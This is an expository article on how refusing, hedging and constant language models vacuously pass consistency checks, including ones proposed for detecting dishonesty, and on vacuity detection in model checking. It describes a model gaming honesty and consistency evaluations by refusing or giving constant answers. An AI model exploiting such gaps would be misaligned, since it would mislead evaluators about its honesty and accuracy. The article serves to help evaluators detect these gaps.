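# Vacuous satisfaction of consistency requirements by refusing, hedging and constant models

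## What a consistency requirement asks of a language model

A consistency requirement is a rule about how a language model's answers to related questions must fit together. The simplest is that a model must not contradict itself. If it answers yes to "Will the bill pass this year?", it may not also answer yes to "Will the bill fail to pass this year?" Researchers use such rules to find mistakes in models, and some hope to catch dishonesty with them, because an evaluator can see that two answers contradict each other without knowing which is right.

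Suppose an evaluator asks a model those two questions in separate conversations, and the model declines to answer either. The evaluator has found no contradiction, but she has also learned nothing about the bill or what the model would have predicted. A model that declines every question will do equally well on any pair of questions. It is a degenerate satisfier, which is a model that meets a requirement without doing what the people who set the requirement wanted. A model that hedges every answer can also be a degenerate satisfier, as can a constant model, which gives the same answer to every question.

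### Runs, assertions, refusals and hedges

A run is a prompt together with one reply to it. Most language models generate text partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many runs. When stating requirements, we treat a model as the set of all runs it can produce.

A reply makes an assertion when it commits the model to a statement being true or false, or to a probability for it. "Yes", "No, the bill will fail" and "70%" are all assertions. A refusal, such as "I can't discuss elections" or "I don't know", gives no answer. The developer may have trained the model to avoid the subject, the model may lack the information, or it may have the information and withhold it. Withholding matters a great deal to anyone testing for honesty, but a tester can't detect it from the words "I don't know" alone.

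A hedge has the form of an answer but is compatible with every outcome. "The bill could well pass, although its opponents may yet stop it" is a hedge, because no vote could prove it wrong. A bare "50%" is close to a hedge but still counts as an assertion, because it commits the model to also giving 50% for the bill's failure, and because it will score worse than a forecast of 90% if the bill passes.

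### Three requirements

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work since 2019 and found no agreed definition of consistency; some authors never defined the term. Three requirements recur, however, and each can be stated exactly.

The no-contradiction requirement is the one in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023): no two statements from the system may contradict each other. Let ∀p mean "for every run p", and let asserts(p, S) mean "in run p the model asserts the statement S". Then, for every statement S:

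∀p ∀p′: not (asserts(p, S) and asserts(p′, not-S))

Answering no when asked whether S is true counts as asserting not-S, so a model can also contradict itself by answering the same question yes in one conversation and no in the next. The survey by Novikova and colleagues describes a stronger property, negational consistency, which requires a model to judge S true exactly when it judges not-S false. A model that accepts S must therefore reject not-S, whereas the no-contradiction requirement only forbids accepting both.

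The paraphrase requirement asks for the same answer to two wordings of the same question:

∀p ∀p′: if question(p) means the same as question(p′), then answer(p) = answer(p′)

The hard part in practice is making sure that two questions mean the same thing. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, had GPT-4 write three rewordings of each of 104 forecasting questions and removed the bad rewordings by hand. They still warned that some of the remaining pairs might describe different events.

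If a model states probabilities, the probability requirement is that they obey the laws of probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues used ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), asking the model each question separately. Five of the checks are below, where F(A) is the probability the model states for A.

| Check | What the stated probabilities must satisfy | Runs compared |
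|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(A) + F(not-A) = 1 | 2 |
| Consequence (A implies B) | F(A) ≤ F(B) | 2 |
| Conjunction | max(F(A) + F(B) − 1, 0) ≤ F(A and B) ≤ min(F(A), F(B)) | 3 |
| Conditional | F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) | 3 |
| Expected evidence | F(A) = F(A given B) × F(B) + F(A given not-B) × (1 − F(B)) | 4 |

Hardly any forecaster meets the equalities exactly, so Paleka and colleagues allowed small violations. They treated the stated probabilities as betting prices, computed the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them, and counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. Giving 50% and 60% to two opposite outcomes allows a profit of about 0.01. OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks they built from prediction-market questions, so a competent model does not pass the test by default.

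F maps each question to a number between 0 and 1. A refusal is not a number, so the formulas don't cover it, and the evaluator has to decide how to handle it.

### Why these are requirements on sets of runs

No single run can break the no-contradiction requirement. The reply "Yes, the bill will pass" violates it only if another reply commits the model to the bill's failure. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed the general theory of such requirements for computer security in *Hyperproperties*. They model a system as a set of traces, where a trace is the record of one execution. An ordinary requirement, which they call a trace property, is a set P of permitted traces, and a system T satisfies it when every one of its traces is permitted (T ⊆ P). A hyperproperty is a set H of permitted *systems*, and T satisfies it when T itself is a member (T ∈ H). One of their examples is a mean response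 time of at most a second over all executions. One slow execution does not determine whether a system complies, because the others may be fast enough to bring down the mean.

*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to machine learning, using a bank's credit model as an example. A tester can check the requirement "A person with no income should be denied a loan" with one run of the model. Checking that someone the model has turned down would still be turned down if their income fell takes two runs, one for each income.

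If an evaluator asks about the bill's passing and its failing in one conversation instead of separate ones, both answers appear in one trace, and an ordinary trace property is enough to forbid an inconsistency between them. The test is also much weaker, because the model has its first answer in context and can match it.

A safety property forbids some bad event that an observer can detect in finite time and that nothing later can undo. Clarkson and Schneider extend this to sets of traces. In a k-safety hyperproperty, the bad event is a set of at most k finite traces, and no further trace can repair it. *Reductions for Automated Hypersafety Verification* (2019) uses the example of determinism, which is 2-safety because two runs with the same input and different outputs refute it. The no-contradiction and paraphrase requirements are 2-safety for the same reason, while the expected-evidence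 check in the table needs four runs. Clarkson and Schneider also proved that checking a k-safety hyperproperty on one system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on k copies of it together. Evaluators do something similar on a sample of runs when they compare answers across transcripts.

The standard notation for all this is HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*. Older temporal logics describe one trace at a time, with symbols such as □ for "at every step". HyperLTL adds names for traces, so that a formula can compare several. With I for inputs and O for outputs, a typical formula is

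∀p ∀p′: □(I(p) = I(p′)) → □(O(p) = O(p′))

and it reads: for all runs p and p′, if the inputs agree at every step, then the outputs agree at every step. The names p and p′ may pick out the same run. When a run is just one prompt and one reply, □ has nothing to do, and the formula becomes the paraphrase requirement with "is identical to" in place of "means the same as".

### What happens when runs or assertions disappear

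All the formulas so far begin with "for all runs", and none contains a "there exists". If a set of runs satisfies a formula of this shape, so does every subset, because any pair of runs in the subset is also in the larger set, where no pair violates the formula. Clarkson and Schneider call such hyperproperties subset closed, and they prove that every safety hyperproperty is subset closed.

Subset closure helps programmers, who often start from a loose specification that permits many behaviours and narrow it step by step. It guarantees that narrowing won't violate a requirement that was already met. Requirements that some run must *exist* carry no such guarantee. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among them. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies the policy. If runs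 are removed until the program always outputs the secret bit, it violates the policy, even though it could already behave that way.

Subset closure creates a loophole in tests of language models. Finkbeiner and Hahn (2016), in *Deciding Hyperproperties*, use this property to decide whether any set of traces satisfies a purely "for all" formula. They need to check only sets containing a single trace, because removing the other traces from a satisfying set cannot violate the formula. An empty set satisfies the formula trivially, since there is nothing to check. Both theories exclude that case by stipulation. Finkbeiner and Hahn require a non-empty set, and Clarkson and Schneider define a system as a non-empty set of executions. The stipulation does not help with language models, though, because a refusing model has at least one run for every prompt but makes no assertions.

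Replacing assertions with refusals needs a separate argument from deleting runs, because the run remains with a refusal as its reply. In the no-contradiction formula, "asserts" occurs only inside the "not", so an assertion can break the requirement but can never help to satisfy it. If the formula held before, it will therefore still hold after any assertion is replaced with a refusal. The same is true of the paraphrase requirement if the evaluator compares only assertions. If she compares all replies, a yes and a refusal count as a mismatch, so a model that refuses one wording must also refuse the other to pass. Under the probability requirement, a refusal leaves a gap where the formula needs a number, and an evaluator who drops the incomplete sets of questions has in effect deleted runs.

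If refusals do not count as mismatches, a model can make a consistency requirement easier to meet by refusing. Answering ten wordings of a question leaves 45 pairs of answers to keep consistent, but answering one and refusing the other nine leaves none. Software engineers know a version of this problem that concerns a single run of a system. According to the newsletter Computer Things, a system that just sits there satisfies every safety property, since it never does anything bad.

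### Consistency as a test of honesty

An evaluator can check a model's consistency without knowing the truth or having access to the model's beliefs. Checking whether its answers are true ordinarily requires knowing the truth. Checking whether it reports what it believes is harder still, since that seems to require some access to its beliefs. In the framework of Fluri and colleagues, a consistency rule specifies how the true answers to a set of questions must be related, given how the questions are related. If a model's answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, though the evaluator cannot tell which. This works even where the model is better than any human judge. Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69% when Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored the board in ways that make no difference to the game. Consistency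 checks also work before anyone can know the answers. For example, Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from questions that will not resolve until 2028.

Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could help detect lies as well as errors, assuming that consistent answers come more easily to someone telling the truth. A liar has to keep a false story consistent across conversations, whereas an honest speaker can go back to the same beliefs each time. This seems plausible for a model that answers, but it doesn't help detect dishonesty in one that stays silent, since it has no story to keep consistent. A violation also doesn't prove a lie, because a sincere model with muddled beliefs will contradict itself too.

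There is some evidence that consistency and accuracy go together. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested on prediction-market questions, violations of the conditional check correlated with forecasting error at 0.92. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on these questions but −0.36 on a second set drawn from news articles, where more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the overall correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation also comes from models that had not been adjusted for consistency. When Paleka and colleagues used a wrapper to adjust GPT-4o-mini's forecasts on related questions until they fit together, the forecasts became more consistent on the targeted checks but not reliably more accurate.

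If everything a model asserts is true, no two of its assertions can conflict, so consistency is necessary for truthful answering. It is not sufficient, because a model can repeat the same falsehood every time. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested how well agreement among five replies to the same prompt could distinguish true answers from false ones, using a Llama and a Mistral model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored about 0.84 on false answers that owed little to what the model had learned about the subject. The score fell to about 0.62 on false answers that the model produced by the same kind of recall as its true ones, because it repeated those errors nearly as consistently as it repeated true answers.

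A model can also be consistent because it follows a crude rule. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, then asked again with altered criminal records. The model switched from denying bail to granting it when the record got worse in only 78 cases (5%), far fewer violations than they had found in its forecasts. They attribute this to the small number of facts given about each suspect, which meant that simple rules could produce mostly consistent decisions, whether or not those decisions were legally right. The model could also reply UNDECIDED, and a model that gave that reply for all 1,560 suspects would have had no violations.

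## Which consistency checks refusing, constant and hedging models pass

A model that replies UNDECIDED to every bail question is one of several that never vary their reply. Five such models are enough to show what each consistency check catches and misses. Each has one fixed reply to every question:

- The refuser replies "I can't answer that."
- Always-yes replies "Yes", or 100% if the evaluator wants a probability.
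- Always-no replies "No", or 0%.
- Always-50% replies "50%".
- The hedger replies "Possibly, possibly not."

Always-yes, always-no and always-50% are constant models that make assertions. The refuser and the hedger also give the same reply every time, but that reply asserts nothing, so their results depend on how the evaluator records it.

### Yes-or-no questions

All five models give every question the same reply, so they give the same reply to two wordings of one question and meet the paraphrase requirement. They would pass even if the evaluator's paraphrase had changed the question's meaning.

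A model that always answers yes violates the no-contradiction requirement when the evaluator asks about both a statement and its negation. For example, it answers yes when asked whether a bill will pass and yes when asked whether the bill will fail. If the test contains no such pair, the model passes.

Whether always-no passes depends on what "no" means. If "no" to a question about S asserts not-S, as in the previous section, then always-no contradicts itself too, because its first "no" commits it to the bill's failure and its second to the bill's passing. But if the evaluator takes "no" only as declining to accept S, always-no never asserts anything and meets the requirement just as the refuser does. Similarly, a person who answers no to both "Are you sure the bill will pass?" and "Are you sure it will fail?" has not contradicted herself. The refusal detector used in *Unlearners Can Lie*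 (2026), a study of models trained to forget hazardous knowledge, already counts a bare "No." as a refusal.

Negational consistency is a stronger property that requires a model to judge S true exactly when it judges not-S false. Always-yes fails because it judges S true without judging not-S false, and always-no fails because it judges not-S false without judging S true. The other three models still pass because they never judge anything true or false, and a model that makes neither judgment meets the requirement.

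### Probabilities

Paleka and colleagues used ten checks on stated probabilities, including the five in the earlier table. If a forecaster gives the same probability c to every question, each check becomes an equation or inequality in c, and the forecaster passes if c satisfies it. The check names below are plain-English versions of theirs.

| Check | Condition | With c throughout | Always-yes (c = 1) | Always-no (c = 0) | Always-50% (c = 1/2) |
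|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | F(A) = F(A reworded) | c = c | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Negation | F(A) + F(not-A) = 1 | 2c = 1 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Consequence (A implies B) | F(A) ≤ F(B) | c ≤ c | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Conjunction | max(F(A) + F(B) − 1, 0) ≤ F(A and B) ≤ min(F(A), F(B)) | max(2c − 1, 0) ≤ c ≤ c | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Disjunction | max(F(A), F(B)) ≤ F(A or B) ≤ min(1, F(A) + F(B)) | c ≤ c ≤ min(1, 2c) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
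| And-or sum | F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) | 2c = 2c | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Split disjunction | F(A or B) = F(A) + F(not-A and B) | c = 2c | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Conditional | F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) | c² = c | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Chained conditional | F(A) × F(B given A) × F(C given A and B) = F(A and B and C) | c³ = c | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Expected evidence | F(A) = F(A given B) × F(B) + F(A given not-B) × (1 − F(B)) | c = c² + c(1 − c) | Pass | Pass | Pass |

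A model that gives every question the same probability c passes six of the ten checks, whatever c is. The paraphrase and consequence checks compare c with itself, and the and-or sum compares 2c with 2c. The conjunction bounds hold because 2c − 1 can't exceed c when c is at most 1, and the disjunction bounds hold because 2c can't be less than c. The expected evidence check requires F(A) to equal a weighted average of two conditional forecasts, which are both c, so the average is also c.

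The other four checks restrict c. Negation requires c + c = 1, so c must be 1/2. The conditional check requires c × c = c, so c must be 0 or 1. The chained version has the same two solutions, and the split disjunction allows only 0. Negation therefore has no solution in common with the conditional check or the split disjunction, so combining it with either one excludes every constant forecaster.

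Always-no passes nine of the ten checks, because every relation except negation holds when all the probabilities are zero. An evaluator who leaves out the negation check therefore has no check that detects it. Paleka and colleagues mention the danger of always-50% and note that it passes negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. It also passes four other checks, as the table shows.

Real tests allow some tolerance, so slightly more constant forecasters pass. With the profit threshold of 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues set, any constant between about 45% and 55% passes the negation check. Constants above about 94% or below about 1.3% pass the conditional check. For example, a forecaster that always gives 95% passes, even though 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90 rather than 0.95. Neither range overlaps the one for negation, so every constant forecaster still fails at least one of the two checks.

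Always-50% can't get a perfect score, but it can get a good one. It fails three checks every time and never fails the other seven, so its failure rate is 30% if all ten are equally common. The failure rates that Paleka and colleagues published for o1-mini average 46% on the prediction-market questions and 48% on the news questions. GPT-4o-mini's average on the news questions is 43%. Always-50% does less well when violations are measured by size. The trader's guaranteed profit is 0.17 on the split disjunction, 0.07 on the conditional check and 0.19 on the chained one, or 0.042 averaged over all ten. That is better than o1-mini's 0.06 but worse than GPT-4o-mini's 0.030.

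A forecaster that always answers 50% would pass the accuracy filter that Paleka and colleagues used when they compared consistency with accuracy. They left out forecasters whose Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was above 0.25, and always answering 50% scores exactly 0.25.

The earlier forecasting tests by Fluri and colleagues are even easier for a model that always answers 50%. Alongside negation and paraphrase, they used Bayes' rule, which requires F(A given B) × F(B) = F(B given A) × F(A). For a constant forecaster this becomes c² = c², which holds for every value of c. Always-50% would have no violations on these three checks, whereas GPT-4 had strong violations on 11% of the negation tests, 13% of the paraphrase tests and 59% of the Bayes tests. In the fourth check, the model predicts quantities, such as the men's 100-metre record in five different years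 up to 2040, and the predicted record must never get slower. Giving the same time for every year meets that condition. However, Fluri and colleagues score violations with a rank correlation between the forecasts and the years, which is undefined when the forecasts are all the same, so whoever writes the scoring code has to decide whether a constant forecast passes.

Adjusting a forecaster for consistency can also push it towards 50%. For the negation check, Paleka and colleagues' wrapper around GPT-4o-mini averages the forecast for A with the forecast for A implied by not-A, on a log-odds scale. If the model ignores the "not" and gives 80% for both questions, the implied forecast is 20% and the average is exactly 50%. Fluri and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5-turbo made this mistake. After four rounds of adjustment, GPT-4o-mini's negation failures on the news questions fell from 43% to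 9%, but its failures rose from 88% to 96% on the conditional check and from 75% to 91% on the split disjunction. Its Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. This partly resembles a drift to always-50%, but something else must also have gone wrong, because conjunction failures rose from 20% to 65% and a constant forecaster never fails that check.

A forecaster could pass all ten checks exactly by treating every basic question as an independent fair coin flip. It would give 50% to A, 50% to "B given A", 25% to "A and B", 75% to "A or B" and 12.5% to three events together. It would only have to recognize the words that join the questions. Paleka and colleagues expected that a forecaster without a consistent model of the world would struggle to be consistent across many kinds of check. The ten checks don't guarantee this, though it may be true of the models they tested.

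### How the evaluator records refusals and hedges

The refuser and the hedger don't supply a value for c. Studies differ in what they do with such replies, and three treatments give quite different results:

| Treatment of the reply | Paraphrase | Negation | Consequence, conjunction, disjunction | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Nothing to check |
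| Record it as an answer of its own | Pass | No numbers to add | No numbers to compare | No numbers to multiply |
| Record it as 50% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In their forecasting tests, Fluri and colleagues asked each question three times, or six times at a setting that made the model's replies more random, and took the median forecast. In a few cases the last line of a reply had no valid answer, so they discarded that reply and took the median of the rest. This is sensible for occasional formatting errors, but a model that always refuses would have no forecasts left and therefore no violations. If a model refused two times out of three, its one remaining forecast would count as the median.

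People who verify programs have long known two similar cases. An idle system meets every safety property. A claim of partial correctness is that *if* a program halts, its output is right, so a program that loops forever meets every such claim, including both that its output is even and that it is odd. Verifiers therefore prove separately that the program halts.

Dropping refusals can also distort comparisons between models that answer most questions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which tests accuracy, not consistency, filters refusals out of three of its four tasks and counts them as correct in the fourth. On one filtered task, a set of 14,000 medical prompts, a Llama model refused 633 times before its training for warmth and 50 times after it, so the two versions are scored on slightly different questions. If a model refuses mainly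 where it would have contradicted itself, dropping those questions will make it look more consistent than it is.

If a refusal counts as a separate answer, a model that always refuses is a constant model. *Think Again!* (2025), a study of models' opinions, counts refusals this way when it measures how stable a model's replies are over repeated askings. It places answers on a line from −1 to 1, with neutral at 0, and places refusals off the line, at 0.5i on the imaginary axis. A refusal is then equally far from agreement and disagreement, and distinct from a neutral answer. This measure correctly rates a model that sometimes agrees and sometimes refuses as unstable, but it also rates a model that always refuses as perfectly stable, because all its replies have the same value.

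The choice of how to score UNDECIDED made a large difference in the bail test. Fluri and colleagues ranked it between NO (deny bail) and YES (grant bail), so a move from NO to UNDECIDED after the suspect's record got worse counted as a violation. Most of the 78 violations involved UNDECIDED, and only 10 were flips between YES and NO. Counting only those flips would have lowered the violation rate from 5% to 0.6%.

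In a few tests, the evaluator wants the model to keep refusing. *Unlearners Can Lie* includes a consistency score that measures whether a model that has refused a question about hazardous biology keeps refusing when asked if it is really sure it doesn't know. The score counts only questions that the model refused the first time, so a model that always refuses would get full marks. This is less of a defect than in other tests, because the model is supposed to refuse these questions.

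An evaluator can also make refusal impossible. Paleka and colleagues used software that forced each reply to be a number between 0 and 1. When a forecaster reasoned in prose first, GPT-4o-mini extracted a probability from the prose. If the prose had ended in a refusal or a hedge, GPT-4o-mini would still have had to guess a number. If it converted every hedge to 50%, the hedging model would be scored as a model that always answers 50%, and would fail the conditional check.

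*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a gentler version with two passes. Models may refuse questions in the first pass, and in the second, the prompt tells them to answer the ones they refused. Most models then rarely refuse, so the evaluator gets a nearly full set of answers to compare, but some are answers the model would not have given to an ordinary user.

The evaluator also has to notice that the hedger hasn't answered. The study of warm models finds refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI", and "Possibly, possibly not" contains none of them. A second language model can do better as a judge. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) has a judge give 0 for a complete refusal, 50 for a heavily hedged or indirect answer and 100 for a direct answer, whether or not the answer is right. Such a judge would separate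 the refuser and the hedger from a model that answers, but it would also give 100 to always-yes and always-no.

### Constant models in published results

At least one constant model has appeared in published consistency results, and it scored highest. In *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021) trained several small language models to judge how two sentences are related. They then changed the inputs without changing the meaning, either by swapping the order of the labelled sentences or by replacing the colon after each label with brackets. They measured consistency as the share of a model's judgements that stayed the same. On a task that tested whether two sentences were equivalent, ELECTRA-small labelled every pair "equivalent", so it was 100% consistent under both changes. The larger model, ELECTRA-large, was 92.6% consistent when the sentences swapped places and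 96.4% when the punctuation changed.

ELECTRA-small was also 68.4% accurate, because 68.4% of the pairs were equivalent. ELECTRA-large was 87.7% accurate. Jang and colleagues noticed the problem and concluded that high consistency can't be trusted when accuracy is very low. But 68.4% doesn't look very low when their human annotators scored 59.3% on a small sample of the same task. The problem shows more clearly in ELECTRA-small's predictions, which used only one of the two labels. BART-base was 70.8% accurate and more than 99% consistent under both changes, so it may have given nearly every pair the same label too.

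A constant model would get the maximum on some consistency scores that researchers use. *LUMOS* (2026) collects 11 replies to each four-option question and takes the share that chose the most common option, whether or not it is correct. A model that always chooses B scores 1, the maximum. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses the same kind of score over five runs. A survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), describes a "consistency rate", the proportion of pairs of replies that agree, and a constant model would get the maximum on that too.

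Scores based on wording especially favour the refuser. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) asks a model the same question repeatedly and measures how similar the wording of the replies is. A model counts as consistent on a question if 80% of the pairs of replies are similar enough, and consistent overall if it is consistent on 80% of the questions. A refuser that repeats one sentence word for word would pass at the strictest setting, while a model that words the right answer differently each time could fail.

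A model can also settle on a wrong answer to a particular task, which is a milder fault than giving one answer to everything. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models as agents repeatedly on the same tasks. Overall, agents that behaved consistently were more often correct, but on hard tasks this reversed for three of the four models. Hard tasks produced 61 cases in which one model behaved consistently on one task, and automatic scoring marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct answers in a form that the scoring didn't recognize, so roughly 36 were real errors, still more than half of the 61.

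## How model checkers detect vacuous satisfaction

Hardware engineers ran into degenerate satisfiers in the 1990s and developed automatic tests for them. The tests are part of model checking, which establishes whether a system meets a requirement in every possible run. An engineer models the system as a set of states and the steps between them, and writes the requirement as a formula in temporal logic. A program called a model checker then explores every state the system can reach. If some run breaks the requirement, the program outputs that run as a counterexample, which helps the engineer find the mistake. If no run breaks it, most model checkers report only that the formula holds. *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (Armoni, Fix and colleagues, 2003) describes how engineers came to suspect such reports, because an error in the model or the formula can also produce them.

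The usual example concerns an arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a computer may use a shared connection. Every request to the arbiter should eventually be followed by a grant:

□(request → ◇grant)

Here □ means "at every step" and ◇ means "now or at some later step". Suppose the engineer models the rest of the computer incorrectly, so that no request ever occurs. The statement "if there is a request, a grant follows" is then true at every step, because its "if" part is always false. The formula therefore holds, and it would hold even if the arbiter could not issue a grant.

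### From antecedent failure to a general definition

This problem was first called antecedent failure, after the antecedent, or "if" part, of an implication. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) traces the name to *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology* (Beatty and Bryant, 1994), which describes checking the circuit of an existing 16-bit processor against a high-level specification. An engineer can guard against antecedent failure by writing a second formula by hand to check that the antecedent occurs at least once. As far as Armoni and colleagues knew, this was still the prevailing practice in industry in 2003.

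An engineer who writes these formulas by hand has to think of every condition that might never arise. Some formulas can also hold vacuously without having an "if" part. For example, "the signal stays red until the train has passed" holds whatever the colour of the signal if the train has already passed at the first step.

Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, of IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, proposed a general definition in 1997 and published a longer journal version in 2001. They started from the observation that when a formula holds for an empty reason, some part of it has no bearing on the result. If no request ever occurs, it doesn't matter what is supposed to follow one. A subformula is any part of a formula that is itself a formula, such as ◇grant. Let φ be a formula that holds in a system M, let ψ be a subformula of φ, and write φ[ψ ← χ] for the result of putting χ in place of ψ.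 Then:

- ψ does not affect φ in M if M satisfies φ[ψ ← χ] for every formula χ.
- M satisfies φ vacuously if φ has at least one subformula that does not affect it in M.

The same formula can therefore hold vacuously in one system and non-vacuously in another. The request formula holds vacuously if requests never occur, but not if they occur and the arbiter issues grants only in response.

Beer and colleagues reported that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the part of the model that supplies the system's inputs). Their report summarizes one laboratory's experience, but Armoni and colleagues, most of whom worked at Intel, described similar cases. Intel engineers often had to remove parts of a model, or add assumptions,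 before a model checker could handle it. Vacuity checks helped mostly when these changes had removed something important. One Intel formula forbade a combination of signals from occurring in two consecutive cycles. It passed because a wrong assumption about the environment kept one of the signals false, so the combination could not occur even once.

### Replacing a subformula by true or false

Taken literally, the definition requires the engineer to try infinitely many replacements χ. Kupferman and Vardi proved in 1999 that a single replacement is enough for any one occurrence of a subformula. The right replacement depends on the polarity of the occurrence, which is positive if it lies inside an even number of negations and negative if it lies inside an odd number. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so an antecedent lies inside one more negation than the formula shows. If M satisfies φ, the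 theorem says that ψ does not affect φ in M exactly when

- M satisfies φ[ψ ← false], where ψ has positive polarity, or
- M satisfies φ[ψ ← true], where ψ has negative polarity.

One direction of the proof is immediate. True and false are themselves formulas, so if φ survives every replacement, it survives these.

For the other direction, suppose that ψ has positive polarity and that M satisfies φ[ψ ← false]. Since false holds at no step, replacing it with any formula χ can only add steps at which the subformula holds. With "and", "or", "until", □ and ◇, adding steps at which a part holds can only add steps at which the whole holds. A negation reverses this effect, but an even number of negations restores it. So φ[ψ ← χ] holds wherever φ[ψ ← false] does, and M satisfies φ[ψ ← χ] too. If ψ has negative polarity, suppose instead that M satisfies φ[ψ ← true]. Since true holds at every step,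 replacing it with χ can only remove steps at which the subformula holds, and because the number of negations is odd, this can only add steps at which φ holds.

In other words, the engineer needs to try only the replacement that makes φ hardest to satisfy. For the request formula, the theorem gives these checks:

| Subformula | Polarity | Replace it with | Resulting formula | When the result holds |
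|---|---|---|---|---|
| request | Negative | true | □◇grant | Grants keep occurring, whether or not anyone makes a request |
| grant | Positive | false | □(not request) | No request ever occurs |
| ◇grant | Positive | false | □(not request) | No request ever occurs |
| request → ◇grant | Positive | false | □false | Never |

The whole formula is also a subformula of itself, but replacing it with false gives a formula that no system satisfies. The arbiter therefore satisfies the request formula vacuously in two situations, when no request ever occurs or when grants keep occurring regardless of requests.

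The test requires at most one extra run of the model checker per subformula. To find out only whether a pass is vacuous, an engineer can check just the smallest parts, here "request" and "grant", because if a larger subformula does not affect φ, neither does anything inside it. Purandare and Somenzi (2002), in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, reduced the extra computation further by evaluating a formula and all its altered versions together. The set of states that satisfies one version limits the set that can satisfy another, so the program can reuse much of its work. In most of their experiments, a thorough vacuity check took about as long as ordinary model checking.

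The time needed for vacuity checks varied more at Intel. One property took 1,936 seconds to verify, and its five vacuity checks took 2,051 seconds. Another took 611 seconds to verify, but its four vacuity checks took 16,132 seconds. An altered formula can be much harder to check than the original, even if it looks simpler.

Armoni and colleagues still recommend checking the larger subformulas too, because the results are easier to understand. With the forbidden signals, replacing the whole combination after "in the next cycle" showed the engineer that the combination never occurred after a reset. Replacing one signal inside it gave a longer formula, and she would have had to deduce the same fact from that.

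### Witness formulas and interesting witnesses

A witness formula is a statement that must also be true for a requirement to hold non-vacuously. If the engineer wants to know whether the grant part of the request formula matters, the witness formula is true if a request occurs in at least one run. Engineers had been writing this formula by hand. The theorem lets a program generate it by negating the altered formula □(not request).

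Like the consistency requirements, the request formula still holds if runs are removed, but the witness formula may not. An engineer who simplifies her model can therefore turn a meaningful pass into a vacuous one, and checking the original formula will not reveal the change. This fits Intel's experience that vacuity checks were most useful on models that engineers had simplified.

When the model checker finds that □(not request) fails, it outputs a counterexample, which is a run that contains a request. Since the system satisfies the original formula, a grant must follow the request in that run. The run is therefore an interesting witness, meaning that it satisfies the requirement non-trivially. In general, an interesting witness for a subformula is a run that satisfies φ but not the version of φ with that subformula replaced. The engineer gets this witness from the vacuity check without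 extra computation.

Beer and colleagues found that inspecting an interesting witness exposed a problem in about 10% of the formulas that passed non-vacuously. For instance, an engineer might see a run in which a grant arrives ten thousand steps after the request. The formula allows this because it sets no deadline, but she may not have meant it to.

Different parts of a formula may need different runs as witnesses. Suppose the requirement is "p or q" and the system has two runs, one in which only p is true and one in which only q is true. The system satisfies the requirement non-vacuously, because replacing p with false breaks it in the first run and replacing q with false breaks it in the second. Either run on its own would satisfy it vacuously. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues (2008) point out in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* that the same is true of every single-run system that satisfies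 "p or q". Non-vacuity, like consistency, can therefore depend on a whole set of runs.

### Which vacuous passes matter

Beer and colleagues counted only one of the two situations in the table as vacuous. Their method treats at most one side of an operator such as "if … then" as interesting, and it replaces only the smallest interesting subformula. In the request formula that subformula is "grant", so the method tests whether requests occur. It does not count a system as vacuous because grants keep occurring whether or not anyone asks. Kupferman and Vardi treat all subformulas alike and count both situations as vacuous.

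Whether the second situation is a problem depends on what the engineer wanted. Suppose an arbiter ignores requests and offers the connection to each part of the computer in turn, so that every request is eventually followed by a grant. If the engineer intended this rotation, a report of vacuity is not useful to her, because the arbiter does what the requirement was meant to ensure. If she intended the arbiter to respond to requests, the report shows that it doesn't and that her formula was too weak to detect this. A program given only the formula and the system cannot determine whether the vacuity is a problem, because both are the same in either case.

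Purandare and Somenzi argued for the broader test, which replaces each of a formula's smallest parts in turn. They checked 588 formulas on 88 models, and 470 of the formulas held. They found vacuity in 100 formulas with this test and in 34 with the method of Beer and colleagues. The latter method could handle only 411 of the 588 formulas, so some of the difference may come from formulas it could not examine.

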